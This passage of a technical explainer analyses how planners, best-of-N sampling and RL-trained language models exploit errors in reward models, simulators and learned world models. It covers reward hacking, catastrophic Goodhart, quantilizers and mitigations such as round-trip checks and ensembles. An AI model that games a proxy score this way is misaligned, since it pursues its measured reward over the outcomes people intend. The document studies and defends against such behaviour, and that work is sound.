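The second case is plausible for a narrow gap. No path through it can clear both sides by more than a centimetre or two, so the safe candidates all get similar scores. But a path through a shelf that is missing from the map may appear to have a metre of clearance.

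### What real reward models do

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* tested the theory on real scores, using six reward models to score 10,000 stored answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. The paper reports average scores for three sets of problems, which gives 18 combinations of reward model and problem set. Correct answers had the higher mean in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. About 71% of individual cases had both features. With normally distributed scores, this pattern eventually leads best-of-N to choose wrong answers as N grows.

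The variances may overstate the danger, because unusually low scores increase the variance but answers with those scores are never chosen. In 12 of the 18 combinations, the wrong answers' scores stretched further downwards than upwards. The turning point, n*, also varied enormously. For Llama 3 8B's answers to the GSM8K school mathematics problems, n* calculated from the averages was about 20 for one reward model and about 10^17 for another.

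With one of the smaller reward models, accuracy over all the problems rose from 32.6% with 32 answers to 37.3% with 8,192. But on the problems with reward hacking, where wrong answers eventually scored highest, accuracy stayed near 16% up to 512 answers and then fell to 3.7%. Overall accuracy can therefore keep improving while more sampling makes accuracy much worse on some problems. Each draw of 8,192 came from a pool of only 10,000, though, so one or two high-scoring wrong answers could decide the result for a problem.

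The paper also tests a way to stop sampling before more samples start to lower accuracy. The method fits two normal distributions to the scores, assumes the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers, and stops once N reaches the estimated n*. For the same reward model and a limit of 8,192 samples, this raised accuracy on the affected problems from 3.7% to 7.9% and reduced computation by 28%, with almost no change in overall accuracy.

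Fitting two distributions to the scores is unlikely to work for the warehouse robot. With one safe candidate per 1,000, the safe scores don't form a visible group, so both distributions would be fitted almost entirely to unsafe candidates.

The theory applies to a planner only if the candidates are independent draws from a fixed proposal distribution, each candidate is either safe or unsafe, and the planner chooses the one with the top score. A single round of random shooting meets these conditions. MPPI does not, because it averages its samples, and neither does CEM, because it moves its proposal distribution towards high scores. If those high scores come from errors in the model, CEM may reach the turn with fewer draws than random shooting.

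### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* treats a score as the sum of a true value and an error. It proves that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the candidates that meet a required score falls back to the average of all candidates as that requirement rises. If the error's tail is instead lighter than exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the candidates that meet the requirement rises without limit.

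Suppose the true values are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the errors have the same distribution, a candidate that scores 10 has an average true value of 5. If the chance of an error above x instead falls as x^(−3), a candidate that scores 10 has an average true value of about 0.4, and one that scores 100 has about 0.04, because such a high score nearly always comes from a very large error and an ordinary true value. Errors with exponential tails give a result in between. The average true value rises to a fixed level and stays there as the score increases, which fits the plateaus that *Whether or Where?* found with Laplace errors.

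If safe candidates score a fixed amount more than unsafe ones, apart from a heavy-tailed error, then as the score threshold rises, the safe share of the candidates above it returns to p, the safe share of all candidates, which is one in 1,000. A planner that chooses from above a very high threshold may therefore crash, because an average candidate in the half-blocked aisle hits something.

The paper's other results concern language models trained to earn a high reward. Developers often penalise the trained model for departing from its original behaviour, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Heavy-tailed errors can make this penalty ineffective. Suppose the chance of a reward above x is initially x^(−3), and training raises the frequency of rewards above a million from once in 10^18 answers to once in 100,000. The average reward rises by at least about 10, while the KL divergence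 is only about 0.0003. If those high rewards are errors, the answers are no better than before.

MPPI's exponential weights solve the same kind of problem, maximising the score minus a KL penalty. Averaging therefore doesn't protect the planner, because a candidate with an enormous error in its favour will get nearly all the weight.

A bounded score rules out catastrophic Goodhart in this sense, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* points out. Many planners already have one, because their costs can't fall below zero. But if every passing path has a cost of zero and the planner breaks the tie at random, the chance that its choice is safe goes back to 9%.

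There was no clear evidence of heavy tails in tests of two real reward models. A 1.4-billion-parameter model's scores for random text were roughly normally distributed. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for random text were ambiguous, with one outlier, but its scores for 16,000 answers written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal.

A deliberate search for high-scoring sequences found a best score of 2.2, against an average of 0.3. That sequence was so improbable that a language model producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from its original behaviour, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. These tests measured scores rather than errors, although light-tailed scores usually mean light-tailed errors. The search also covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

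### Errors that depend on the action

If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, stronger selection should keep improving the results. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising hard for the scores of small reward models eventually lowered the true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that the errors depended on the true value, and gives an example of how light-tailed errors can then keep stronger selection from improving the results.

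In this example, true values again have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model makes no error when the true value is above 1 or below −1. Between −1 and 1, its errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The estimate is therefore right on average for every true value, and no error has a heavy tail. Yet a candidate that scores 6 nearly always has a true value below 1, because an error of 5 or more is far more common than a true value of 6.

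A common objection to the theorems is that this kind of dependence is a much more likely cause of failure than heavy-tailed, independent errors. People choose a measure because it works in familiar situations, and it may have little connection with what they want in others. The objection seems right for planners. If the simulator's friction coefficient is too high, every fast turn looks safer than it is, so the errors are not independent. A world model trained on gentle driving is also likely to make its largest errors on violent manoeuvres, so the top-scoring candidates will often be violent ones. Researchers have measured such failures in planners with learned models.

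The heavy-tail result is still a useful warning because it shows that errors can cancel the benefit of selection even when they are unrelated to safety. But finding that the errors have light tails rules out only one of the two problems. To look for the other, an engineer would need to check whether the errors are larger for particular kinds of action, such as turning fast or passing close to obstacles.

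### Matching caution to the scores

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to adjust the selection rule to each prompt. They start from two rules. The first is a softened best-of-N, which picks an answer at random with the same exponential weights as MPPI. The second, from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, makes the weight proportional to the score, so high scores have much less influence. Their own rule moves between the two, becoming more cautious when the best scores are crowded closer to the maximum.

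They call this crowding a heavy tail, but their scores run from 0 to 1 and so can't be heavy-tailed in the sense used above for losses and errors. The two theories are therefore about different properties of the scores, even though both give a reason for caution when tails are "heavy".

The tests covered school mathematics, competition mathematics and multiple-choice science questions, with three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 answers per prompt. As the number of answers grew, accuracy under best-of-N typically rose and then fell, while accuracy under the cautious rule levelled off early. The adaptive rule generally reached a higher peak than the cautious rule and avoided the later fall. It beat all the other rules in some combinations of task, language model and reward model, such as Mistral 7B on competition problems with one of the reward models. In others, it only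 matched the better of best-of-N and the cautious rule. Its main advantage is that users don't have to know in advance which rule to use.

The adaptive rule uses only the scores, so it cannot directly distinguish a justified high score from an error. It also measures crowding relative to the median prompt, so about half of all prompts get the more cautious half of the range, however good or bad the reward model is. Hsu and colleagues add that the crowding estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples and can be misleading when the scores form several separate groups.

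A more basic problem with the cautious rule is that it can make the planner unlikely to pick a rare safe action. Suppose one safe candidate scores 1 and 999 unsafe ones score 0.5. The rule gives the safe candidate only twice the weight of each unsafe one, so the planner picks it about 0.2% of the time. This happens because the rule limits the influence of any single high score, including that of the only safe action.

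### Quantilizers

A quantilizer makes this compromise explicit by picking an action at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a trusted distribution, such as the actions of experienced human drivers. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 as a safer alternative to always taking the top-scoring action.

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is also at most 1/q times as high. This holds however wrong the scores are, even if their errors are correlated or heavy-tailed. If the drivers cause a serious accident in one out of 100,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 10% has an expected accident rate of at most one in 10,000.

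Among rules that never make an action more than 1/q times as likely, a quantilizer achieves the highest expected score. A rule that exceeds this limit for some action could do more than 1/q times the harm, if all the harm came from that action.

A quantilizer has difficulty reaching rare actions. Suppose the trusted drivers nearly always stop at the half-blocked aisle and steer safely through the gap only one time in 1,000. Even if the score ranks that manoeuvre highest, a quantilizer with q = 10% chooses it only 1% of the time. In general, the chance of choosing an action that has probability p under the trusted distribution is at most p/q, so q has to be about as small as p to choose the action reliably. The limit on harm is then about 1/p times the trusted distribution's harm, or 1,000 times in this case.

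That limit is useful only if the trusted drivers have accidents far less often than they steer through the gap. With q = 0.001, the limit is one in 100 if they cause an accident in one decision out of 100,000. At one in 1,000, the limit rises to 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The planner's own proposal distribution can't replace the trusted drivers, because 99.9% of its candidates are unsafe.

Best-of-N has a similar limit. Picking the highest-scoring of N independent draws makes any action at most N times as likely as in the original distribution, so the expected harm is at most N times as high. If that distribution is trusted, keeping N small is therefore a safety measure. But a planner needs at least about 1/p draws to have a good chance of including the rare action, so the limit is again at least about 1/p. When p is 0.001, a 99% chance takes about 4,600 draws, which raises the limit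 to 4,600 times.

The limit also grows quickly if the planner applies the rule to each step of a plan separately. With q = 50% at each of 20 steps, a complete sequence can become about a million times as likely as it was. A planner that quantilizes over complete sequences avoids this, but a complete sequence that gets through the gap is rarer than any of its steps.

Quantilizing is also unnecessary when the possible harm is small and has a known maximum. If the worst outcome is a dented box worth $20, the robot can take the top-scoring action whenever the gain it can count on is worth more than $20. Quantilizing's limit on expected harm matters most when one bad action could do more harm than all the good ones could make up for, such as when people walk through the aisle.

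## What happens when planners act outside their model's training data?

A quantilizer limits harm by staying close to actions that people have already tried. Most planners have no such limit and choose the action with the highest predicted score. When the planner uses a learned world model, that action is often unlike any in the training data, where the model's predictions are least reliable. Researchers call it model exploitation when a planner chooses an action because the model overestimates its score.

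### Why search moves towards the errors

Suppose the robot that scores each path by its clearance has 1,000 candidates, whose true clearances have a mean of −3.1 cm and a standard deviation of 1 cm. The model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 cm for the 900 candidates that are ordinary manoeuvres and 5 cm for the 100 that are violent swerves. Although the errors average zero for both kinds, the top-scoring candidate is almost always a swerve. Its estimated clearance is about 9.7 cm, but its true clearance is about −2.6 cm, so the robot hits the shelf.

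CEM can make this worse. If swerves fill the elite set, the next batch is mostly swerves, and the batch after that is mostly the swerves whose value the model overestimates most.

Gradient-based planners have the same problem. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) write a plan's predicted cost as its true cost minus the model's optimism about it. A step that lowers the predicted cost may therefore lower the true cost, raise the optimism, or both. Early in a search, the true cost can usually still fall a lot. Close to a good plan, small adjustments hardly change the true cost, so most of any further drop in predicted cost comes from rising optimism.

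### How small errors grow over a plan

A world model usually predicts one step at a time, starting each prediction from the last. Suppose each step adds an error of 1 cm to the robot's predicted position along the aisle. If the errors are randomly forwards or backwards, they partly cancel, and the total after 20 steps is typically about 4.5 cm. If they are all in the same direction, the total is 20 cm. A planner that looks for the action sequence with the best predicted ending favours sequences whose errors are in the same direction.

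If the robot's motion also magnifies the gap between its predicted and actual positions by 10% per step, as a skidding vehicle's might, the same one-step errors add up to 57 cm. The one-step errors can also grow, because once the predicted position has drifted, the model may be predicting from a state that no real robot has been in, such as halfway through a shelf.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces this use of the word "exploit" to at least 1996. The phrase "model exploitation" caught on after papers by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and Janner and colleagues in 2019. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game. The agent learned to move in ways that kept the model's monsters from shooting, but these moves failed in the real game. Janner and colleagues used short rollouts from real states to keep errors from building up. Tian, Wen and Li (2026),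 in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, also cite a 2019 paper by Boney and colleagues, in which a search's true return fell over its iterations while its predicted return stayed high.

### A longer search can lose a plan that worked

Tian and colleagues measured how often this happens with published world models. Other researchers had described CEM as comparatively robust with these models. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and the world model predicts how actions change that state. The planner scores each plan by the distance between its predicted final state and the latent state of an image of the goal, where a shorter distance is better.

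In the main tests, each plan had 25 actions, in five blocks of five. In each of 30 iterations, CEM drew 300 action sequences and refitted its distribution to the best 30. After each iteration, the researchers ran the current plan from the start in the task's simulator, which served as the real environment.

In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door between two rooms. When a planner used the world model DINO-WM on 148 of these problems, its success rate rose to 56% after 11 search iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling through all 30 iterations of the standard search. On all 61 problems where the comparison was possible, the failed final plan had a lower predicted cost than an earlier plan that had worked.

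To see why, the researchers ran 50 candidates from the same iteration and compared their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10, about 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44% carried over, so CEM was selecting mostly on model error.

They then tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. For each, they counted how many problems at least one iteration's plan solved, and how many of those the final plan failed to solve. TwoRoom is another task with a door, Cube and Reacher involve robot arms, PushT involves pushing a T-shaped block, and PointMaze is a maze. A dash marks an untested pairing.

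| Task | World model | Solved problems that CEM lost | Solved problems that MPPI lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | 52% (64 of 122) | 68% (75 of 111) |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 14% (15 of 104) | 32% (35 of 110) |
| Cube | LeWM | 16% (25 of 152) | 17% (25 of 151) |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | 7% (12 of 165) | 7% (13 of 185) |
| Reacher | LeWM | 47% (64 of 137) | – |
| PushT | LeWM | 8% (15 of 178) | – |
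| PushT | JEPA-WM | 6% (3 of 48) | – |
| PushT | DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 46) | – |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 50) | – |

The share lost may exaggerate the harm of a long search because it counts every borderline plan that works after one iteration and narrowly misses after the next. On Cube, CEM lost 25 problems by this measure, but its success rate fell only from 68% at its best iteration to 64% at the last, a net loss of about eight problems out of 200. On Wall with DINO-WM, the net loss was about 25 problems out of 148.

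These are all failures to reach a goal in a simulated task, such as stopping on the wrong side of a wall or dropping a cube far from its target. The study did not measure accident rates.

### Familiar actions in unfamiliar combinations

If a planner exploits its model by choosing extreme actions, clipping every action to the range in the training data could help. On Wall, clipping cut CEM's share of lost problems from 52% to 37% and raised final success from 39% to 52%. On TwoRoom, it cut the share lost from 7% to 1%, but success also fell, from 77% to 70%. On Cube, the share lost stayed at 16%.

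Only 3% of the actions on Cube were outside the training range to begin with. The failing plans combined actions that were ordinary on their own into a sequence that the model mispredicted. A limit on each action can't exclude such plans. For example, a limit on steering angle wouldn't stop the warehouse robot from swinging left and right until its load tips over.

The failures on Wall with DINO-WM, which account for the highest loss rates in the table, came largely from a labelling error. In the training images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the positions stored with those images record only one. The model learned both rates and underestimated by half how far an action moves the position, while its validation loss looked normal. CEM exploited this with actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, CEM's success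 rose to 82% and its share of lost problems fell to 5%. The original failures are therefore weak evidence of how models extrapolate, but they do show that a planner can find a defect that ordinary validation misses.

Novelty scores, which measure how unlike the training data something is, did little to identify the failing plans. The table gives the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen failing plan as more novel than a randomly chosen working one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

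| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 51% | 55% |
| Distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training data | 47% | 46% |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 56% | 63% |
| Share of planned actions outside the training range | 63% | 56% |

The first three scores use only the model's predictions, and the planner has already run 30 iterations to make those predictions end at the goal. The goal is usually a familiar place, so a false prediction of reaching it looks much like a true one. On Wall, the predicted final states of all but one of the failing plans were as close to the training data as a real image is. An engineer who checked only whether the warehouse robot's predicted destination looked normal could approve a failing plan, because the prediction would show the robot safely at the far end of the aisle.

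### Reading the actions back from the prediction

Tian and colleagues' remedy, the round-trip check, tests whether a plan's actions can be recovered from the states the model predicts for them. They train a small network on recorded data to estimate which actions led from one state to the next. The planner applies this network to the predicted states and penalises any difference between the estimated actions and the planned ones.

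The network estimates only the sum of the actions in each five-action block, because many blocks connect the same two states. For example, a step left followed by a step right ends in the same place as the reverse. On TwoRoom, the network predicted the sum almost perfectly, while a version that predicted each action did no better than guessing the average.

The planner then ranks its candidates by

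ĉ + β × (σ_c/σ_r) × r

where ĉ is the predicted cost, r is the average squared mismatch, and β is a constant. σ_c and σ_r are the standard deviations of ĉ and r across the current candidates, and their ratio puts both quantities on the same scale.

With the check, CEM's final success rate rose from 39% to 76% on Wall, from 64% to 79% on Cube and from 77% to 81% on TwoRoom. MPPI's success rate on Wall with JEPA-WM rose from 56% to 94%. In the tests with reported timings, planning took 0.2% longer on Wall and 3.1% longer on Cube. On Wall, stopping CEM at its best iteration gave only 56%, tripling the candidates gave 45%, and penalising disagreement among five world models, a more common remedy, gave 61%.

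The check can help even if it can't identify a bad plan on its own. It only has to penalize the bad plan more than a good plan for the same problem, by enough to outweigh the difference in predicted cost.

Replanning reduces the benefit of the check. The standard procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 iterations and lets the agent plan again after carrying out its first plan. With two plans, CEM succeeded in 88% of problems without the check and 89% with it. With replanning on Cube, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%.

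The check can also lower success when the planner has few errors to fix. With the check, CEM's success rate fell from 67% to 52% on PushT with JEPA-WM, and from 100% to 92% on PointMaze. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend running the plans from each iteration on about 50 problems, and adding the check only if later iterations fail on many problems that earlier ones solved.

The check also can't correct a prediction that is wrong but consistent. If a shelf is missing from the map, the warehouse robot's steering commands match its predicted path even though that path goes through the shelf.

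### Why an imperfect model can almost always be exploited

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation in terms of reversed preferences. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value J is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards discounted. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

J_real(A) > J_real(B) but J_model(B) > J_model(A)

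The paper proves that such a pair exists whenever the set of policies includes some policy along with every sufficiently small adjustment to it. The exceptions are when the model ranks all the policies exactly as reality does, and when every policy has the same value, either in the model or in reality.

The proof compares how a small change to a policy affects its real value and its value in the model. If a change raises the real value and lowers the model's value, the two values rank the old and new policies in opposite orders. Such a change exists unless both values rise fastest in the same direction. If they do so for every policy, the two values must rank all policies the same way. The result still holds when the set includes only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state.

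However, the two policies in a reversed pair may be almost equally good, and a planner may never choose either. The theorem also assumes finite numbers of states and actions, but steering and speed are continuous. And it doesn't apply to a fixed batch of 1,000 candidates, because a finite set doesn't include every small adjustment to each candidate. The paper leaves open which finite sets are free of reversals. A planner that keeps adjusting its candidates, as CEM does, searches a set closer to those the theorem covers.

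The paper then asks when large reversals are impossible, meaning cases where the model and reality disagree about two policies and each prefers its own by more than ε. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1. Let δ be the model's worst one-step error, which is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any set of next states. Large reversals are impossible if the planning horizon is at most

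H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The horizon H is 1/(1 − γ), where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. With ε = 1, the most a single step can earn, H is 11 steps when δ is 1% and 101 steps when δ is 0.01%. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model about 100 times as accurate.

The formula holds because, within the horizon H, any policy's value in the model differs from its value in reality by at most ε. If one policy is better than another by more than ε in the model, the other can't be better by more than ε in reality, because the differences for the two policies would then total more than 2ε. For the same reason, the policy that looks best in the model is at most 2ε worse in reality than the policy that is actually best.

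But δ is the error for the worst state and action, so it can't be estimated from accuracy on ordinary driving. If the model is completely wrong about one unfamiliar turn, δ is 100% and H drops to two steps. The guarantee is therefore of little use to a planner that leaves its model's training data, unless something limits its actions.

### Planners that were equally over-optimistic

Not every planner with a learned model shows this decline. On two of Tian and colleagues' thirteen combinations, CEM lost none of the 96 problems it had solved, and on four others the planner lost at most 8%.

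Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, found no sign that one kind of planner exploits its model more than another. The study compared MPPI and CEM with a planner that uses derivatives to improve a plan step by step, with or without a sampled plan as its starting point. The world models were trained entirely on logged data. In two simulated tasks, a robot drove to a series of goals among hazards, and each episode ended at the first safety violation.

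Every planner overestimated its return by about the same amount. The average overestimate was between 2.05 and 2.19 with a horizon of 10 steps, and between 2.41 and 2.56 with 30 steps. Younger expected this, because the models' estimates of reward beyond the horizon are deliberately biased towards the best outcomes in the data.

Giving MPPI and CEM 128 times as many samples didn't reduce violations. On the simpler task, MPPI's violation rate went from 23% to 24% and CEM's from 18% to 26%, over 120 episodes each. That is too few episodes to show whether CEM became less safe.

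This doesn't contradict the results on Wall, because the extra samples made each round larger without adding rounds. MPPI and CEM had only six rounds per decision, whereas the decline on Wall began after the 11th round. Younger's sampling planners also searched over only 20 numbers at the shortest horizon, two per action.

Most violations in these tests came soon after a plan that broke the safety limit even in the model, not after a false pass. With a safety margin of at least 10 cm, this was true of 93% to 98% of each planner's violations. The planner had found no plan that passed, and the robot had no fallback, so it carried out the best plan available. For the derivative-based planner with a sampled start, a violation followed about 0.04% of the plans that passed and about 3% of those that didn't. MPPI and CEM showed a similar gap.

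On the simpler task, the same planner had a violation in 57% of episodes with no margin and 7% with a margin of 50 cm. On the harder task, which had more obstacles, the violation rate fell at first as the margin grew, then rose to 43% at 50 cm, probably because so few plans could stay that far from every obstacle.

### Judging plans instead of optimising them

A world model may be useful for comparing plans even if a long search can exploit its errors. Liu and colleagues tested this on AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. They kept the world model fixed and used derivatives to adjust each plan up to 90 times. The true error, which is the distance from the intended state after execution, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 adjustments and was 23.4 after all 90. The predicted error fell throughout, and the gap between predicted and true error nearly doubled,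 from 8.6 to 16.7.

The researchers then took 300 moments from AntMaze episodes and ran eight plans from each of three sources, resetting the simulator to exactly the same state before each plan. The sources were the planner's own search, recorded actions from similar situations, and a generator trained on recorded action sequences and the states they led to, to propose actions for a given goal.

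| Source of the plans | Correlation between predicted and true ranking | How often the model picked the best of eight | True error of its pick | Average over-optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Trained generator | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Picking at random would find the best plan 12.5% of the time, so the model's ranking of the search results didn't help find it, though its ranking of the other plans was useful. This may be partly because the search pushes every plan to a low predicted cost, which makes the plans harder to tell apart. But that wouldn't explain why the search results were also so much worse than predicted.

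In full episodes on AntMaze, the long search reached the goal 67.6% of the time. Executing a single generated plan succeeded 44.7% of the time, while generating 100 or 200 plans for each level of the hierarchical model and executing the best-rated ones succeeded 78.7% of the time, so the model's ratings were useful. Making five short adjustments to each generated plan, with a penalty for moving far from the original, raised success to 89.1% and used about a 26th of the long search's computation. In a separate test with one world model, the success rate was 84.0% with no adjustments, 94.7% with two and 90.7% with twenty.

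These results favour a short search over a long one, though Liu and colleagues did not test CEM or MPPI. The generator may also miss rare safe actions because it learns from recorded behaviour. If nobody has steered through the half-blocked aisle, it may never propose the manoeuvre that would work.

### What hand-written simulators leave out

A hand-written simulator has no training data, but its equations are good approximations only under certain conditions, and a planner can exploit their errors too. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes many of the usual simplifications. Most simulators treat contact as a force at a few points or as a simple spring, although real surfaces deform, stick and slip. Simulated motors usually respond without the lag of real ones, and simulated people tend to move in fixed patterns. Simulators also often leave out wear,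 heat and loose joints.

Some of these errors matter most for rare actions. A battery's voltage drops under heavy load, which reduces the force the motors can produce. Aljalbout and colleagues say that simulators rarely include this effect. It would never matter when the warehouse robot drives gently, but halfway through an emergency swerve the robot might be unable to turn as hard as planned.

Simulators also save time by replacing detailed shapes with simple ones and checking for collisions only at intervals. If the simplified model of a shelf leaves out a bracket that sticks out by 3 cm, the simulator will wrongly approve a path that passes 2 cm from the shelf at that point, no matter how many times the test is repeated.

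Simulators can also predict motion correctly but leave out its consequences. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, point out that most don't model damage, so a robot that slams a door or knocks over a glass can still count as successful. Their software gives each object a health score of 100 and reduces it when forces, temperatures or contact with liquid exceed the object's limits. For forces, the damage at each time step is

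Λ × max(load − threshold, 0)

where Λ and the threshold depend on how fragile the object is. Users have to set these values by hand, and the formula is only a rough approximation of how things break.

Balaji and colleagues used the software to test GR00T, a general-purpose robot control model from NVIDIA. It opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts, but did so without causing damage in only 4%. It turned on a stove in 88% of attempts, but without causing damage in only 8%. These tests used trained policies, but a sampling-based planner would have the same problem if its cost function rewarded only speed and reaching the goal, because slamming a door would score better than closing it gently.

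Adding damage to the simulator also changed how a real robot behaved. Balaji and colleagues trained one policy on ordinary demonstrations and another after removing every demonstration in which an object lost more than 5 of its 100 health points. They then ran each policy on a robot arm, 10 times shelving a cereal box and 10 times pouring water near a laptop. Completion rates were similar, at 70% and 75%, but unsafe behaviour, such as toppling fragile objects or spilling water on the laptop, fell from 75% of trials to 15%.

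### Why walking transfers better than hammering

The newsletter Understanding AI compares two tasks to explain why some skills learned in simulation work on real robots and others don't. The robotics company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and reported that the real robot could then walk without any changes. Training in simulation worked much less well when researchers tried to teach a robot to hammer a nail. Brian Machado, chief executive of Bracket Bot, says the floor is easy to simulate because it "doesn't do anything". A hammer moves in the robot's hand, and a small error in the simulated forces between them can make training favour a grip that works only in the simulator.

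This explanation simplifies walking, which also depends on contact and friction. Aljalbout and colleagues note that real floors have debris and unpredictable changes in grip. A walking robot may cope better because it can correct a small slip with its next step, while a hammer that twists out of the hand is harder to recover. The block-pushing robot described earlier also showed that a simulator doesn't always need to model every force accurately.

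In the half-blocked aisle, driving between fixed shelves is more like walking, because the simulator mainly needs an accurate map and a good model of the robot's own motion. Pushing a loose box out of the way is more like hammering, because the simulator must also predict whether the box will slide, tip over or jam against a shelf, and a small error in the modelled friction may change that prediction.

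## Can a planner recognise unfamiliar actions without losing the safe one?

A planner that considered only familiar actions would exploit its model less. But in the half-blocked aisle, the safe manoeuvre may be one that nobody has driven. A rule that rejects unfamiliar actions would then reject that manoeuvre along with the false passes, so the robot would stop every time.

A test that counted only accidents would give a perfect score to a robot that avoided them by never doing its task. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, where a robot arm had to lift an open bag of sweets. They counted stalls, in which the arm spilled nothing because it never lifted the bag, separately from spills and successes.

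### Penalising disagreement

A common way to detect unfamiliar actions is to train several models on the same data, each from a different random starting point. Such a group is an ensemble. Where data are plentiful the models tend to agree, and where data are missing nothing forces them to. The planner can then rank its candidates by

predicted return − λ × u

where u is the estimated uncertainty, such as the spread of the models' predictions, and λ sets how cautious the planner is.

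In 2018, Chua and colleagues introduced PETS, which runs each candidate through an ensemble of models and averages the scores. It has no penalty for disagreement between the models, so a candidate that one model scores far too high can still be chosen. Two methods from 2020 added such a penalty. MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, subtracts it from the reward at every step. MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, ends the run with a large negative reward at any step where disagreement exceeds a threshold. Both train a policy from logged data, but a planner can apply the same penalties to its candidates.

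Suppose the warehouse robot has five models. It scores each path by the mean predicted clearance minus the standard deviation of the five predictions, so λ is 1, and it stops unless some path scores above zero. In one aisle, the models predict clearances of 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 cm for a gentle turn, and −4, 2, 8, 10 and 14 cm for a swerve. The swerve has the higher mean, 6 cm against 3 cm, but its standard deviation is 6.3 cm, so it scores −0.3, while the gentle turn scores 2.4. The swerve would in fact hit the shelf, so the penalty has removed a false pass.

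In the next aisle, boxes block the gentle turn, and the swerve is the only safe action. The models make the same five predictions for it as before, so the robot rejects it and stops. If λ were 0.9, the swerve would score 0.3 and the robot would get through. But two actions whose predictions have the same mean and spread get the same score at any λ, so the robot would also accept a swerve that hits the shelf if the models made the same predictions for it.

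An ensemble also misses errors that all its models share. Five models trained on dry concrete may all predict the same path across a patch of oil. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) found that disagreement between models can stay low even when their predictions are consistently wrong. The paper's safety filter compares each prediction with what the robot then observes, and becomes more cautious as the errors grow. This can help after a few small slips, but not if the first error causes a crash.

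### Uncertainty is not the same as danger

*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested whether better models or uncertainty penalties make a planner safer. A simulated robot crossed a 10-metre arena, using a laser scanner to sense eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The planner drew 50 candidate action sequences of ten steps each.

The study compared four world models trained on the same 200 episodes: a physics formula with a learned correction, a fully learned network, a recurrent latent model and an ensemble of three. The best had about half the squared prediction error of the worst. To check whether the difference in error mattered, Wang used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin, in this case one unit of reward, about a quarter of the usual range. An ordinary test may show no significant difference only because there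 is too little data.

The three single models were equivalent by this test, over 200 episodes each. The best and worst of them were also equivalent to each other when used with random shooting, CEM and MPPI. The ensemble was not equivalent to the single models. It predicted more accurately than two of them, but the robot collided in 38% of episodes with the ensemble and in 12–18% with the single models. The paper's abstract claims that all four models were equivalent, which the results contradict.

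The equivalence may arise because errors shared by all candidates don't change their ranking. If a model adds 3 cm to every clearance, the best path still ranks first. But the planner also uses the clearance to decide whether to move at all, so that path may be a false pass. Accuracy can therefore matter for safety even when rewards are equal.

The second experiment kept the model and planner fixed and added one term at a time to the cost function. The table shows the share of episodes with a collision.

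| Added term | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the model | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Collision risk, learned from past crashes | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

The uncertainty penalty made collisions more common, if anything. Wang gives no significance test for the rise from 26% to 34%. If the two sets of 200 episodes were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time. Both sets used the same starting conditions, so a paired test might give a clearer answer.

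The model's uncertainty was almost unrelated to danger, as its correlation with closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. The correlation was slightly negative near moving obstacles, because their motion is easy to predict once the scanner has detected them. The penalty therefore moved the robot towards predictable places, some of which were next to obstacles.

But the planner's basic cost included only the distance to the goal and a small penalty for effort. It had no collision term, so the uncertainty penalty was the only safety term. MOPO and MOReL use uncertainty penalties to keep a planner from relying on bad predictions, and they depend on the reward to define which outcomes are bad. The experiment shows that uncertainty can't replace a collision check, but it leaves open whether an uncertainty penalty would reduce false passes in a planner that already has one. Wang also limits the claim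 to tasks with hidden information and abrupt costs.

### Filters that treat uncertainty as failure

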